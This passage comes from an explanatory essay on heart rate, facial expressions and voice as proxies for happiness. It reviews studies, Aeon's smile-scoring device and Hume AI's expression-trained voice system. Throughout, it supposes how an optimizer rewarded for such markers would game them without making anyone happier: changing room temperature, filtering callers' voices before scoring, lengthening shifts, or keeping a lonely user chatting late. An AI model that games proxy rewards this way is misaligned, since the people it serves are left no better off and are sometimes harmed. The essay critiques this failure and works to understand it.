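Regular exercise raises resting variability. Ghazzal and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 16 randomized trials in healthy adults, in which training increased SDNN, RMSSD and high-frequency power. Exercise is probably the best case for variability as a target, because exercise programs also relieve depressive symptoms in many trials. A system that got sedentary people moving would raise the marker and might well improve their lives.

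The system would have to score RMSSD over more than a single afternoon. During exercise, RMSSD falls below 5 ms at about half of a person's maximum effort, and it can take hours to recover after a hard session, so a system that scored each afternoon separately would discourage exercise. Long hours of intense physical work are also associated with lower variability at night. A warehouse worker and a weekend cyclist may both be exhausted on Monday and have quite different readings.

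It is also unclear whether higher variability causes the improvement in mood. Fitness could improve both separately, which would fit the Belgian study, where active people had higher variability ten years later but less depressed people did not. If so, training is still a good idea, but its effect on variability is a by-product.

### Drugs that raise variability

Beta-blockers reduce the effect of the sympathetic nerves on the heart. Atenolol and metoprolol both raised RMSSD and high-frequency power in patients with coronary artery disease, and carvedilol did the same in patients with heart failure. Ghazzal and colleagues note that the heart failure patients whose variability rose most also tended to have the largest improvement in the heart's pumping, which may also have made them feel better. However, these studies do not show how the drugs affected mood. In the cortisol experiments, propranolol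 slowed healthy men's hearts during a stressful test without significantly reducing how stressed they felt. Together, these findings are further indirect evidence that a drug can change heart-rate variability without changing how a person feels, but the evidence is weak because the drugs, doses and people all differed.

Antimuscarinic drugs block the receptors through which the vagus nerve slows the heart. As expected, they lower heart-rate variability at ordinary doses, but at low doses they raise it, possibly by acting on the brain in a way that increases vagal activity.

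Karmakar, Khandoker and colleagues (2011), in *Sensitivity of temporal heart rate variability in Poincaré plot*, measured SD1, which is RMSSD divided by the square root of two, in five healthy people. At rest, SD1 averaged 28.7 ms, equivalent to an RMSSD of about 41 ms. An atropine infusion cut it to 4.5 ms. A week later, the volunteers wore a low-dose scopolamine patch behind the ear overnight, and SD1 rose to 69.9 ms, equivalent to an RMSSD of about 99 ms.

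In Karmakar and colleagues' experiment, a scopolamine patch, usually worn against seasickness, more than doubled volunteers' heart-rate variability. In Ungaro and colleagues' data, heart-rate variability differed by only about 3 ms between days when people felt emotionally stable and days when they did not. Scopolamine can cause drowsiness and a dry mouth, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to raise happiness by a matching amount. But Karmakar and colleagues did not ask the volunteers about their mood, so the claim that it would stay flat is a conjecture until someone runs the trial with a mood scale.

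Drugs that help people can move heart-rate variability in the wrong direction. Ghazzal and colleagues describe a study of patients with schizophrenia in which those taking antipsychotics that strongly block muscarinic receptors, such as olanzapine, had much lower variability than those taking haloperidol or risperidone. A system that chose between these drugs by heart-rate variability would be comparing a side effect and would not learn which drug had reduced a patient's auditory hallucinations.

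If a designer forbade the system to recommend drugs, it could still obtain higher heart-rate variability readings in several other ways. When people in an experiment were exposed to subarctic winter cold, their heart rates fell and their variability rose, probably because cold air on the face stimulates the vagus. A system that controls the heating could learn to use this effect without any knowledge of physiology. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can produce higher readings than a healthy rhythm, so software that fails to recognize it would score the illness as an improvement. Variability can also rise after overwhelming stress, which Hernandez and colleagues call a "parasympathetic rebound". Researchers have seen this in long-distance truck drivers and doctors on call, and a system that treated high readings as proof of a good day could end up lengthening their shifts.

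## Facial expression coding

The face has two advantages over the heart as an affect marker. In the American laboratory studies of coherence, expressions and other behavior followed feeling more closely than bodily signals did. Facial expressions also tend to differ between pleasure and displeasure, whereas a racing heart can accompany either. But most people can control their expressions more directly than their heart rate, and almost anyone can smile on request.

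### How people and software code a face

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System (FACS) in 1978. It breaks expressions into action units, each a visible movement produced by one muscle or a small group of muscles. Action unit 12 is the lip-corner pull, in which a muscle running from the cheekbone to the mouth draws the corner of the lips up and back. Action unit 6 is the cheek raise, in which the ring of muscle around the eye lifts the cheek and wrinkles the skin at the eye's outer corner. A smile that combines the two is called a Duchenne smile, after the French neurologist Guillaume Duchenne, who argued in 1862 that the muscle around the eye responds to real joy and not to the will.

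FACS only describes movements. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response* explains that inferring happiness from action units 6 and 12 requires an added rule of interpretation. The review covered 55 studies of reactions to consumer products and found that researchers applied such rules inconsistently.

Human coders train for many weeks, and experts reach agreement of about 0.80 on individual action units, according to Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) report in *More than just smiling* that one certified coder spent about 200 hours on 264 clips of five seconds or less, which is about 45 minutes a clip. Any system that watches faces all day therefore has to use software.

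A typical program finds the face in each video frame, locates landmarks such as the eyelids and mouth corners, and compares the pattern with examples that human coders have labeled. It then gives each action unit a score. With well-lit, posed faces seen from the front, such programs agree with expert coders more than 90% of the time. Barrett and her co-authors also describe a 2017 competition that used everyday photographs, in which accuracy fell below 83% and a stricter measure called F1 was below 0.65. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of reported movements that really occurred, with recall (*R*), the share of real movements that the program reported:

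F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The stricter measure is necessary because a useless program can still have high accuracy. If a movement appears in 10% of frames, a program that never reports it is 90% accurate but has a recall of zero.

Nine years later, the software is still more accurate for some facial actions than for others. Manokara and colleagues used FaceReader, a commercial program that scores 25 facial actions, and only 10 of these reached an F1 of 0.65 against a single human coder, whose mistakes may explain some of the disagreements. Both parts of the Duchenne smile were among the 10. A company can therefore measure smiles cheaply and fairly well, but it is less certain what a correctly measured smile indicates about the person.

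### How often happy people smile

Amusement is the most favorable case. *Coherence between emotion and facial expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) collects experiments that staged a single funny event and counted how many people reacted.

| Event | People who smiled or laughed | People who showed a Duchenne smile |
|---|---|---|
| One joke | 57% | 23% |
| Being tickled | 61% | 15% |
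| An unexpected amusing event | 90% | Not given |
| An experimenter clowning around | 100% | 100% |

Across seven studies, the average within-person correlation between amusement and smiling ranged from 0.56 to 0.73. No other affect marker discussed so far does as well. If someone watches a series of cartoons, their smiles are quite a good guide to which ones they found funny.

The link is much weaker for other pleasant feelings. When people looked at pictures, the correlation between how pleasant they found each one and activity in the smiling muscle was 0.04 for men and 0.36 for women in one study, and about 0.30 for both sexes in another. The correlation was about 0.20 for sounds and 0.10 for words. Electrodes on the cheek measured the muscle directly in these experiments, so the low correlations cannot be due to coders missing faint smiles. The pictures may have been too dull to move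 anyone's face, but Reisenzein and colleagues thought weak emotion could not explain the gaps they found between feeling and expression.

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies of happiness and five other emotions. The complete predicted expression accompanied the emotion in only about 13% of cases. Counting partial expressions raised the figure to 23%. The correlation between the strength of a feeling and the strength of its expression averaged 0.30. They concluded that emotions do not reliably produce their expected expressions. Critics replied in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) that the same results show a substantial association, larger than 76% of the pooled effects in personality and social psychology.

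Both sides are describing the same numbers. A correlation of 0.30 is strong enough to support a theory that emotions influence faces, but too weak for a machine to infer how one person feels. These averages also combine six emotions, and the correlation is probably higher than average for amusement and may be lower for quieter kinds of happiness.

Studies outside the laboratory disagree in much the same way. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, in which 8 of 55 winners and 25 of 119 showed a Duchenne smile. Interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than reported happiness did. But in *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis, the within-person correlation between positive feeling and positive expression after winning a point was 0.58.

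Facial expressions may depend a good deal on having an audience. In *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context*, viewers' reported feelings during films predicted only 3 of the 20 facial movements examined, and neither part of the Duchenne smile was among them. Only 29 viewers saw an amusing film, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. Still, a phone camera may record very little facial evidence of enjoyment when someone reads a good novel alone.

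### Pleasant feelings that don't show as smiles

Manokara and her colleagues asked 163 young Dutch speakers to sit alone in front of a camera and tell a story for each of 22 positive emotions about a time they had felt it. The speakers then watched the recordings and chose the few seconds in which they thought each emotion showed most strongly. FaceReader coded the 3,541 clips, and the researchers looked for movements that were more common with one emotion than across the whole set.

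| Characteristic facial pattern | Emotions |
|---|---|
| None found | Admiration, *amae* (the pleasure of depending on someone's kindness), awe, being moved, feeling respected |
| Found, but not marked by smiling | Determination, gratitude, hope, inspiration, interest, moral elevation, pride, relief, sexual desire |
| Found, and marked by smiling | Amusement, elation, excitement, positive surprise, schadenfreude, sensory pleasure, tenderness, triumph |

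Grateful people may still have smiled, since people smiled during most of their stories. Lip corners went up in 89% of the amusement clips, which was 21% more often than average, so they must have gone up in roughly 74% of clips overall. Smiling was only somewhat more common for the eight emotions in the last row.

The researchers call these effects small, but comparing pleasant emotions with unpleasant ones would probably have produced larger effects. They also left out calm and peacefulness because these last longer than a typical emotion, so the study provides no evidence on how contentment looks. This is a large omission for research on experienced wellbeing, since contentment may fill far more of a good life than triumph does.

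A system rewarded for smiles would have a slight incentive to favor some pleasures over others. It would get more reward from a joke than from relief after a medical test, and more from a rival's embarrassing mistake than from a friend's kindness. Someone whose days were shaped by this incentive might smile more and still feel that something was missing.

### Smiles without happiness

Barrett's review found that most studies don't report how often an expression occurs without the emotion it supposedly shows. A smile detector's accuracy in identifying happiness depends on this rate. In the earlier shop counter example, only 40% of smiles came with happiness.

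People smile for many reasons besides happiness, such as to greet someone, apologize or hide their anger at a boss. According to Penn State's *Measuring and Manipulating Emotions*, researchers in one study expected Duchenne smiles when participants talked about happiness or pride, but observed them when participants talked about injustice.

The Duchenne smile is a poor safeguard against faking. Barrett and colleagues cite several experiments in which people deliberately produced one without being happy, and a broad enough grin pushes up the cheeks whether or not the person is happy. Changing the optimizer's target from "smiles" to "Duchenne smiles" would therefore only reward broader grins.

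The brain produces posed and felt smiles differently. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, explain that one system of nerves moves the face when people feel an emotion and another moves it when they choose to. Brain damage can destroy either system and spare the other, so some patients can smile on request but not at a joke, and others the reverse. In most people the two systems work together, so a typical smile is partly felt and partly managed. Software would have to separate the two from a few muscle movements.

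#### Smiles from electricity and illness

Duchenne showed that electrodes could produce a smile without the person's involvement. He applied them to the face of an old man whose skin had little feeling, and photographed the lifelike expressions that formed as the muscles contracted. Bostrom's machine would do much the same thing on a larger scale.

Stimulating the brain has less predictable results. In 1998 the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried and his colleagues described a 16-year-old girl whose frontal cortex they had stimulated in one area while investigating her epilepsy. A weak current made her smile and a stronger one made her laugh. She also felt amused, and explained her laughter by whatever was in front of her, such as the people standing around. In 2006 Sperli and colleagues reported a patient who smiled and laughed without feeling amused when they stimulated another area, the cingulate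 cortex. These are single patients, but they are direct evidence that electrically produced smiles can come with quite different experiences.

Pseudobulbar affect, which can follow a stroke or accompany multiple sclerosis, causes outbursts of laughter or tears that don't match patients' feelings and that they struggle to stop. Some epileptic seizures also consist of laughter, often without amusement. Patients generally find these episodes distressing or embarrassing. Dextromethorphan combined with quinidine makes the outbursts of pseudobulbar affect less frequent, so a system rewarded for laughter would receive less reward when the treatment worked.

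#### Happiness without smiles

Parkinson's disease commonly stiffens the face and reduces spontaneous expression, a symptom called a masked face. In experiments where they watched films, patients have often moved their faces less than healthy people while reporting similar feelings. Even patients' families can mistake the mask for sadness or boredom. Depression is also common in Parkinson's disease, which makes it harder to tell whether a patient with a blank face is content or badly needs help.

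People with facial paralysis may be unable to smile. In Möbius syndrome, a rare condition present from birth, the nerves that move the face do not develop properly. Facial expression coding would give a person with this condition the same score whether they were happy or sad. A happiness optimizer that relied on this score could keep trying to cheer up someone who is already happy, or learn that nothing it does for that person earns any reward and stop trying.

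### Aeon's smile-scoring system

In July 2024, the Japanese retailer Aeon introduced "Mr Smile", a device that scores employees' smiles, in about 240 stores. It was a tool for customer service training, not a happiness optimizer, but it shows how quickly people can improve a facial score.

An employee greets the device, which analyzes more than 450 points on the face along with the volume, clarity and pitch of the voice. According to the Japanese trade site IoTBiz, it scores features of the smile, such as the eyes and mouth, on a 100-point scale and gives immediate feedback. Employees earn points, move up through levels and face harder tasks as they improve. Managers can follow each person's progress, compare stores and praise those with the best results. Aeon had complained that some employees did not raise the corners of their mouths far enough, a movement coded as action unit 12.

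The company first tried the device in eight stores with about 3,400 employees. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Teaching How to Smile Beautifully* reports that staff practiced for 30 seconds each day after arriving at work, and that Aeon planned to give certificates to those who did well. After three months, staff smiled at and greeted customers about 1.6 times as often as before.

That figure came from observers' covert visits to the stores, which is an advantage because employees were not performing for the machine. The improvement carried over to real customers. But the published accounts mention no comparison stores and do not give the starting rate. If the rate was the share of encounters with a smile and a greeting, it could have risen from 10% to 16% or from 60% to 96%. The Star, carrying a story from the *South China Morning Post*, reported the result as an improvement in "service attitude"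 of up to 1.6 times, although the observers had recorded behavior.

The reported results include no measure of staff wellbeing. Aeon described the device as something for employees to enjoy. Some may have enjoyed it, since a short game at the start of a shift is a small burden, but others may have resented it. Critics told the newspaper that forcing workers to smile to a standard looked like another form of customer harassment. The concern has some basis, because nearly half of 30,000 workers surveyed by Japan's biggest union that year reported harassment by customers. A worker facing an abusive customer may need to show displeasure or walk away, and a rule that rewards smiling makes both harder.

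Suppose the staff at the imaginary shop counter smiled 1.6 times as often, in 640 of their 1,000 moments instead of 400, but were no happier than before. If the 240 additional smiles were spread evenly across the moments when they had not been smiling, only 16 would come in happy moments. The share of smiles that came with happiness would drop from 40% to 27.5%, and anyone still using the old figure would greatly overestimate how happy the staff were.

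### What smiling for work does to people

Psychologists call it surface acting when employees show emotions they do not feel. Ute Hülsheger and Anna Schewe (2011) combined 95 studies of how employees manage their emotions and found that surface acting correlated at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 with exhaustion and other signs of strain. Deep acting, in which employees try to feel the emotion they are showing, was only weakly linked to strain. A camera that scores smiles would generally give both the same score.

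In most of those studies, employees reported their acting and their exhaustion in the same questionnaire, so the correlations cannot establish which came first. Tired people feel less cheerful and may have to fake it more. A hostile manager could also cause both. Someone who fills in a questionnaire on a bad day may give gloomy answers to everything.

Studies that follow people over time rule out some of these explanations. Hülsheger, Lang and Maier (2010) surveyed 151 trainee teachers twice and found that surface acting predicted later increases in strain, but strain did not predict later surface acting. Scott and Barnes (2011) followed bus drivers for two weeks and found that their mood worsened on days when they did more surface acting. This compares each driver with himself or herself on other days, but a difficult route or a rude passenger could still have caused both the acting and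 the bad mood.

Only an experiment that requires some people to display an emotion, and not others, can settle whether the requirement itself does harm. Goldberg and Grandey (2007) ran a simulated call center and told some participants to sound enthusiastic and hide their frustration, while others could express themselves as they liked. Those given instructions reported more exhaustion afterwards and made more mistakes on their order forms. This is direct evidence that a required display can be tiring, although the experiment tested voices rather than faces, took only a short session and had no lasting consequences for anyone's job.

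The evidence on whether the device tired Aeon's employees is indirect. The trial suggests that training and scoring can increase smiles, and other research suggests that faking cheerfulness wears people out, but neither shows that the device made anyone more tired. Customers may also have smiled back, which could have made some shifts more pleasant. A simple, inexpensive survey of staff in the eight trial stores and in eight others would have addressed the question.

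### Can posing a smile make someone happier?

According to the facial feedback hypothesis, facial movements influence feelings as well as express them. If it is correct, smiling is partly a cause of happiness, so a system that got people to smile would do them some good even if the smiles were posed at first.

In the best-known test, in 1988, Fritz Strack and his colleagues asked people to rate cartoons while holding a pen either between their teeth, which makes the mouth smile, or between their lips, which prevents it. The participants did not know the study was about smiling, so they had no reason to give the answers the researchers hoped for. Those holding the pen in their teeth rated the cartoons 0.82 points funnier on a ten-point scale. Wagenmakers et al. (2016) reported that when 17 laboratories repeated the experiment, the difference was only 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.11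 to 0.16.

The replication had filmed its participants, unlike the original study. *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces* (Ras, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which Noah and colleagues ran the task with and without a camera and found the effect only without one. Another group also found the effect without video recording. People who know they are being watched may pay less attention to signals from their own bodies. If so, this is a problem for any system that scores smiles, because the camera that measures a smile might remove the benefit of making it.

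The evidence is stronger for more obvious poses. An international team that included supporters and critics of the hypothesis tested 3,878 people in 19 countries. Imitating a photograph of a smiling person, or following instructions to move the muscles of a smile, increased reported happiness whether or not participants were looking at pleasant pictures. The results for holding a pen were less conclusive. Participants who copy a smile can guess what the researchers expect more easily than those who hold a pen, so some of the increase may reflect a wish to be helpful.

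A meta-analysis of 138 experiments estimated the average effect of facial feedback at about 0.2 standard deviations. If that is right, about 58% of people posing a smile would feel better than the average person not posing one, compared with 50% if posing had no effect. But posing would change nearly every face from not smiling to smiling.

The within-person correlation between naturally occurring smiles and amusement is around 0.65, so a smile two standard deviations above someone's usual level would ordinarily suggest that their amusement was up by about 1.3 standard deviations. A posed smile of the same size would improve how they felt by perhaps 0.2, less than a sixth as much. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different studies and describe slightly different feelings, but it suggests that a system rewarded for smiles would get most of its apparent success from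 a change in the marker alone.

The small benefit of posing is compatible with the research on surface acting. In the feedback experiments, people held a smile for only seconds and usually had no feelings to hide. A cashier who smiles through an eight-hour shift may be hiding boredom, pain or anger for much of it. The experiments measured feelings during or soon after the pose, so they give little reason to think the benefit lasts or accumulates.

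#### Paralyzing the frown

Botulinum toxin, often sold as Botox, weakens muscles by blocking nerve signals to them. Doctors use it to smooth the lines between the eyebrows, and some psychiatrists wondered whether patients who could no longer frown would feel less depressed. If they did, changing a facial marker directly would have improved how they felt.

In the first controlled trial, Axel Wollmer and colleagues (2012) gave 30 patients with depression a single set of injections of either the toxin or a placebo. Six weeks later, depression scores had fallen by 47% in the treated group and by 9% in the placebo group. Other small trials also reported large benefits.

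Patients can test their own foreheads in a mirror, however, so it is hard to keep them from knowing which injection they received. Those who find they cannot frown may expect to feel better and report that they do. They may also like how they look, or find that other people treat them more warmly. Any of these could produce a real benefit without feedback from the muscles to the brain.

A larger trial by Mitchell Brin and colleagues (2020) was less encouraging. It tested two doses of the toxin in 255 women with depression. After six weeks, those on the lower dose scored 3.7 points better than those on placebo on a 60-point scale. This difference just missed statistical significance, though the differences at three and nine weeks were significant. The higher dose did no better than placebo. Both doses relax the frown muscles, so facial feedback alone doesn't explain why the higher one failed.

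The injections may still help some patients, and the possible benefit is larger than the improvement in mood from a posed smile. But the change in the marker is even larger. For about three months, the treated muscles can barely lower the brow, whatever the patient feels. A camera that scored frowns would have recorded a large improvement at both doses, including in women whose depression had not changed.

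## Tone of voice

Smiling changes the voice by altering the shape and length of the vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips. This shifts its resonant frequencies, so people on the phone can often hear that someone is smiling. Voice recordings are also easy to collect, because companies already record customer calls and many people now talk to software every day.

### What a microphone picks up besides words

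Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, typically around 120 times a second in men and 200 in women. The ear responds to ratios, so researchers often express a change in pitch from *f*₁ to *f*₂ in cents, or hundredths of a semitone:

change in cents = 1,200 × log₂(*f*₂ / *f*₁)

A pitch rise of 150 cents takes a voice from 200 to about 218 vibrations a second. Loudness depends mainly on the air pressure below the vocal folds. Software measures pace, in syllables per second, and the number and length of pauses. Roughness comes from irregular vibration, which software estimates from how much neighboring cycles differ in length and strength. In a trembling voice, pitch and loudness rise and fall rhythmically. According to *Even violins can cry*, cold, fatigue and anxiety can all cause a tremor, so an anxious speaker may sound much like someone who is cold.

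Most of these features reveal arousal better than valence. Arousal tenses the muscles around the vocal folds and makes people breathe harder, so the voice becomes higher, louder and usually faster. This happens to football fans whether their team has just scored or just lost. Contentment and sadness can both make a voice soft and slow.

In *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Johannes Wagner and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on podcast clips that listeners had rated. The best network's agreement with the listeners was about 0.75 for arousal and 0.64 for valence, where 1 is perfect agreement. The valence figure was unusually good for a system that received only sound, but the researchers traced it to the words, which the network had learned to pick up from the audio. A score presented as a measure of tone of voice may therefore partly reflect what the person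 said.

### Who supplies the label

A voice model learns to predict either how speakers sound to other people or how they say they felt, depending on whether listeners or the speakers themselves labeled its training recordings. If a hotel receptionist with a headache greets a guest in a convincingly cheerful voice, a prediction of happiness is correct for a model trained on listeners' labels but wrong for one trained on speakers' labels.

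A model that accurately predicts how listeners judge a voice may still be poor at predicting what speakers report feeling. If listeners' average judgment correlates at 0.3 with speakers' own reports, a model that predicts that average perfectly will also correlate at 0.3 with those reports.

Hume AI is a New York company that builds emotion-related voice software. Its *Expression Measurement API FAQ* explains that each score reflects how likely an average person would be to describe an expression with a given emotion word. The scores are "not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing." In *Hume CEO Alan Cowen on Creating Emotionally Aware AI*, a 2023 interview by The Cognitive Revolution, the company's founder said it also ran surveys in which people reported their own feelings and guessed those of the person they were talking to. Hume AI assigned the tasks at random so that its models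 would not confuse an expression with the speaker's age, sex or ethnicity.

### Predicting mood and depression

A fair test uses speakers who are not in the training data. Otherwise a network can recognize a patient by voice and output the diagnosis it learned for that patient.

One of the largest such tests, a 2025 study by Alexa Mazur and colleagues in the *Annals of Family Medicine*, evaluated a tool from the company Kintsugi that analyzes at least 25 seconds of speech. The researchers trained it on 10,442 adults and tested it on 4,456 others. The labels came from the speakers' own answers to a standard depression questionnaire. The tool flagged 71% of those whose answers indicated at least moderate depression and correctly cleared 73.5% of the rest.

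These rates are well above chance, but they would produce many false alarms in a population where depression is less common. If 100 of 1,000 people are depressed, the tool will flag about 71 of them and about 239 of the other 900, so only 23% of the people it flags will be depressed.

Victor Otani and colleagues (2026) reported better figures from WhatsApp voice messages in Brazil. When people outside the training group described their week, the best model classified about 92% of the women and 75% of the men correctly. The study was small and compared diagnosed patients with volunteers, so medication or how each group recorded its messages could account for some of the difference in their voices.

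Both studies sort people into groups, whereas a happiness optimizer has to detect whether one person feels better than an hour ago. Aaron Weidman and colleagues (2020) tested whether the voice reveals such changes in *(Not) Hearing Happiness*. In three studies, participants repeatedly reported how happy they felt and supplied audio recordings. Acoustic features predicted changes in happiness barely better than chance, and human listeners did not do much better. Voice models have improved greatly since then, so the result no longer shows what software can do. But the listeners' poor performance suggests that everyday changes in happiness may alter the voice too little for any model to detect.

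Hume AI advertised that analyzing expression as well as words cut the error rate by a factor of 2.4 when its software inferred the mood of video bloggers (*Emotional intelligence for any application*). The rate could have fallen from 48% to 20%, for example, or from 12% to 5%. Cowen said the software was predicting whether people reported having felt depressed while speaking. This again compares different recordings and shows little about one person's ups and downs.

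### Changing the voice

For decades, companies have trained employees to sound cheerful on the phone. In Goldberg and Grandey's simulated call center (see the previous section), people told to sound enthusiastic ended up more exhausted. Software can now give such instructions during the call. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in 2019 that the insurer MetLife used a program called Cogito, which prompted agents when they talked too fast or sounded tired. MetLife credited it with a 13% rise in customer satisfaction, which doesn't measure how the agents felt.

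Alcohol changes speech too. In a 2001 experiment, Harry Hollien and colleagues recorded volunteers sober and at controlled levels of intoxication. As people became drunker, their pitch usually rose, their speech slowed and they stumbled over more words. About a fifth showed no change or the opposite change. A program that treats higher pitch as excitement could score drunkenness as an improvement in mood, even in someone who is miserable.

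Stimulants can make people speak more fluently. Gina Marrone and colleagues (2010) gave 11 recreational users methamphetamine, MDMA (ecstasy) or a placebo on separate days and had them describe films. On methamphetamine they talked more, with shorter pauses and better fluency, and said they felt more alert. On MDMA they were less fluent and found it harder to concentrate. The experiment is direct evidence that a stimulant can change the voice and some feelings together, but it covers only the hours after a dose. A recording made at methamphetamine's peak would miss the low mood and exhaustion that often follow.

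A company can also change the sound of a voice in transmission without doing anything to the speaker. Software can imitate a smile by shifting a recording's resonant frequencies as stretched lips would. In tests with English speech, listeners heard the altered voices as more smiling and generally more positive. In *Algorithmic voice transformations reveal the phonological basis of language-familiarity effects*, researchers made happy, sad and frightened versions of one recording of a Frenchwoman saying she had forgotten her jacket. Any difference between the versions' happiness scores is a marker-only change, because the recording was altered after she spoke and her feelings while speaking were the same for every version.

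In 2024 the Japanese company SoftBank announced software that makes angry callers sound calmer to call-center workers without changing what the callers say. This may spare the workers some distress, but it doesn't resolve the callers' complaints. A system rewarded for calm-sounding customers could score well by applying the filter before it measured the call, even if the customers were still angry.

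### Hearing yourself sound happier

The same technology produced an unusual case in which changing a marker did change what people felt. Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers’ emotional states*, asked people to read a story aloud while listening to themselves through headphones. Software gradually made the voice in the headphones sound happier, sadder or more afraid. Participants did not know beforehand that this would happen, and most never noticed.

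According to *DAVID*, a description of the software used to alter people's voices, speakers' moods shifted toward the emotion they heard in their own altered voice. They did not correct for the change, which suggests that people don't constantly check how emotional they sound. Aucouturier and colleagues call this the first evidence that hearing one's own voice can affect one's emotions. One explanation is that people work out how they feel partly by observing themselves, much as they judge a friend's mood from how the friend sounds.

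This is direct evidence, and it is stronger than that from many experiments with posed smiles because the manipulation was secret, so participants could hardly guess what the researchers expected. In a later experiment by Louise Goupil and colleagues (2021), people talked through how they would feel in various situations while software made them sound happy or sad. Their answers shifted with the voice, but the effect disappeared in those who detected the manipulation. An app might therefore lose the benefit if it told users what it was doing, but hiding it would mean manipulating their moods without consent.

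It also matters who hears the altered voice. Lund University, where some of the researchers worked, suggested that the software might change the emotional atmosphere of online meetings. If only the other people in the meeting hear the cheerful version, the speaker gets no feedback from it, even though a program analyzing the call would record a happier voice. The original experiment lasted a single session, so it didn't show whether people would still feel better after a month of hearing themselves sound cheerful, or would get used to it.

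### Hume AI

Alan Cowen, a psychologist who had led research on emotion and computing at Google, founded Hume AI in March 2021. Three years later the company raised $50 million and introduced its Empathic Voice Interface, or EVI, a conversational system that other companies could build into their products. In *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface*, the company promised that EVI would learn from users' reactions "by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction." Cowen said that the AI would learn directly from "proxies of human happiness." Hume AI was selling something close to what Hibbard proposed in 2001.

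#### What the system was to maximize

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Cowen thought raters were too few and too superficial. In the 2023 interview, he described replacing them with the reactions of the people in the conversation.

First, Hume AI's models turn a speaker's tone and facial movements into numbers. The company then inserts these numbers among the words of recorded conversations and trains a language model on the result, so that the model learns which sentences tend to precede a laugh or an irritated sigh. Finally, the company rewards the model for language that leaves people satisfied instead of frustrated. Cowen said these reactions could come minutes or hours later, or days later with regular users.

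The name "reinforcement learning from human expression" fits this procedure well, but Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, uses it for a narrower technique that adjusts the system's output toward the preferred qualities of a human voice. Hume AI described the training of EVI 3, released in May 2025, in nearly the same words. With this technique, the system can earn reward for a pleasing voice regardless of the user's mood.

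The 2024 announcement gives no formula for EVI's reward and refers in different places to satisfaction, happiness and users' preferences. The announcement also doesn't specify how much a laugh counted relative to a sigh, or whether a reaction the next day counted.

#### The stated safeguards

Hume AI also set up a nonprofit, The Hume Initiative, to write ethical guidelines. The company's *Use case guidelines* required all commercial users of its software to follow them. According to *I'm hopeful but wary of "empathic" AI*, a product manager said in 2024 that the company vetted every use. For phone calls, it required written consent from the people who would be talking to the AI.

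The guidelines anticipate several failures that Goodhart's law would predict. The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being* calls for using several measures at once, so that a gain in one does not hide a loss in another. It recommends randomized tests of an algorithm's effect on wellbeing before release, and warns that observation alone cannot show causation. It also notes that people are not always better off smiling, and that viewers welcome horror in a horror film.

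The monitoring requirements grow with the number of users and the risk. An app with more than a million daily users who spend over an hour a day on it should track four measures in at least 10,000 randomly chosen users every day, and publish anonymized results. Any application whose benefits do not substantially outweigh its drawbacks should be withdrawn.

These rules are much stricter than those most software companies set themselves, but a developer could meet them without asking anyone how they feel. The guidelines sort measures into three tiers, with positive facial and vocal expressions in the top tier alongside people's own reports of their feelings, and heart-rate variability in the lowest. Where the rules require a single top-tier measure, a developer could train a system to make people laugh and then monitor it by counting laughs. A developer could meet even the strictest requirement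 by combining expressions, rates of harmful behavior, sleep quality and heart-rate variability. The guidelines advise developers to add self-reports, but the numerical requirements don't make them mandatory.

#### Whether users felt better

The launch announcement reports no trial measuring users' wellbeing after they talked to EVI, and none appears to be public. Contrary Research lists customer results, including 40% lower operating costs at one company and a 70% increase in follow-through on therapy tasks at another. Completing more therapy tasks may well help people, but it is still a measure of behavior.

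The closest evidence is a trial of ChatGPT by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), who randomly assigned 981 people to use it for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one. At first, the voice versions seemed to leave people less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day were also lonelier, though lonely people may have used it more. The trial shows that researchers can measure what happens to users after a conversation. They did not reward the chatbot when users sounded cheerful, so the trial cannot show what effect that reward would have.

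#### Is expression a better target than engagement?

Cowen argued for using expression partly because he saw problems with the usual target, engagement. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?* (2022), he argued that algorithms built to increase the time people spend on an app may make them feel worse. If a post makes someone furious and they spend an hour arguing about it, that hour counts as a success under an engagement target, while a system that recognized the anger could treat it as a sign that something had gone wrong. The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* add that an AI that can detect emotions but pursues sales or engagement may learn to exploit them.

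Cowen is right about the furious user. Unlike time on an app, expression at least indicates whether a person feels good or bad. Problems arise when a designer has to combine many moments of expression into one reward. Suppose a woman talks to a voice assistant on a lonely evening, and software rates her cheerfulness each minute from 0 to 10. The numbers below are invented.

| What the assistant does | Minutes | Average cheerfulness | Total |
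|---|---|---|---|
| Tells two jokes and says goodnight | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| Helps her plan a difficult call to her sister | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Chats pleasantly until one in the morning | 180 | 4 | 720 |

A system that maximizes the average happiness in her voice will tell the jokes. One that maximizes the total will keep her up talking, as a system optimized for engagement would. Neither will help her make up with her sister, although that might improve her whole year.

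Cowen answered that AI should predict how its actions will affect people's wellbeing over the next week, month and year, and give that priority over other goals. This would favor the call to the sister if the predictions were good and the system could observe what followed. But the system records her only while she is talking to the assistant, which is a small part of the year, and people tend to answer a warm voice warmly out of politeness.

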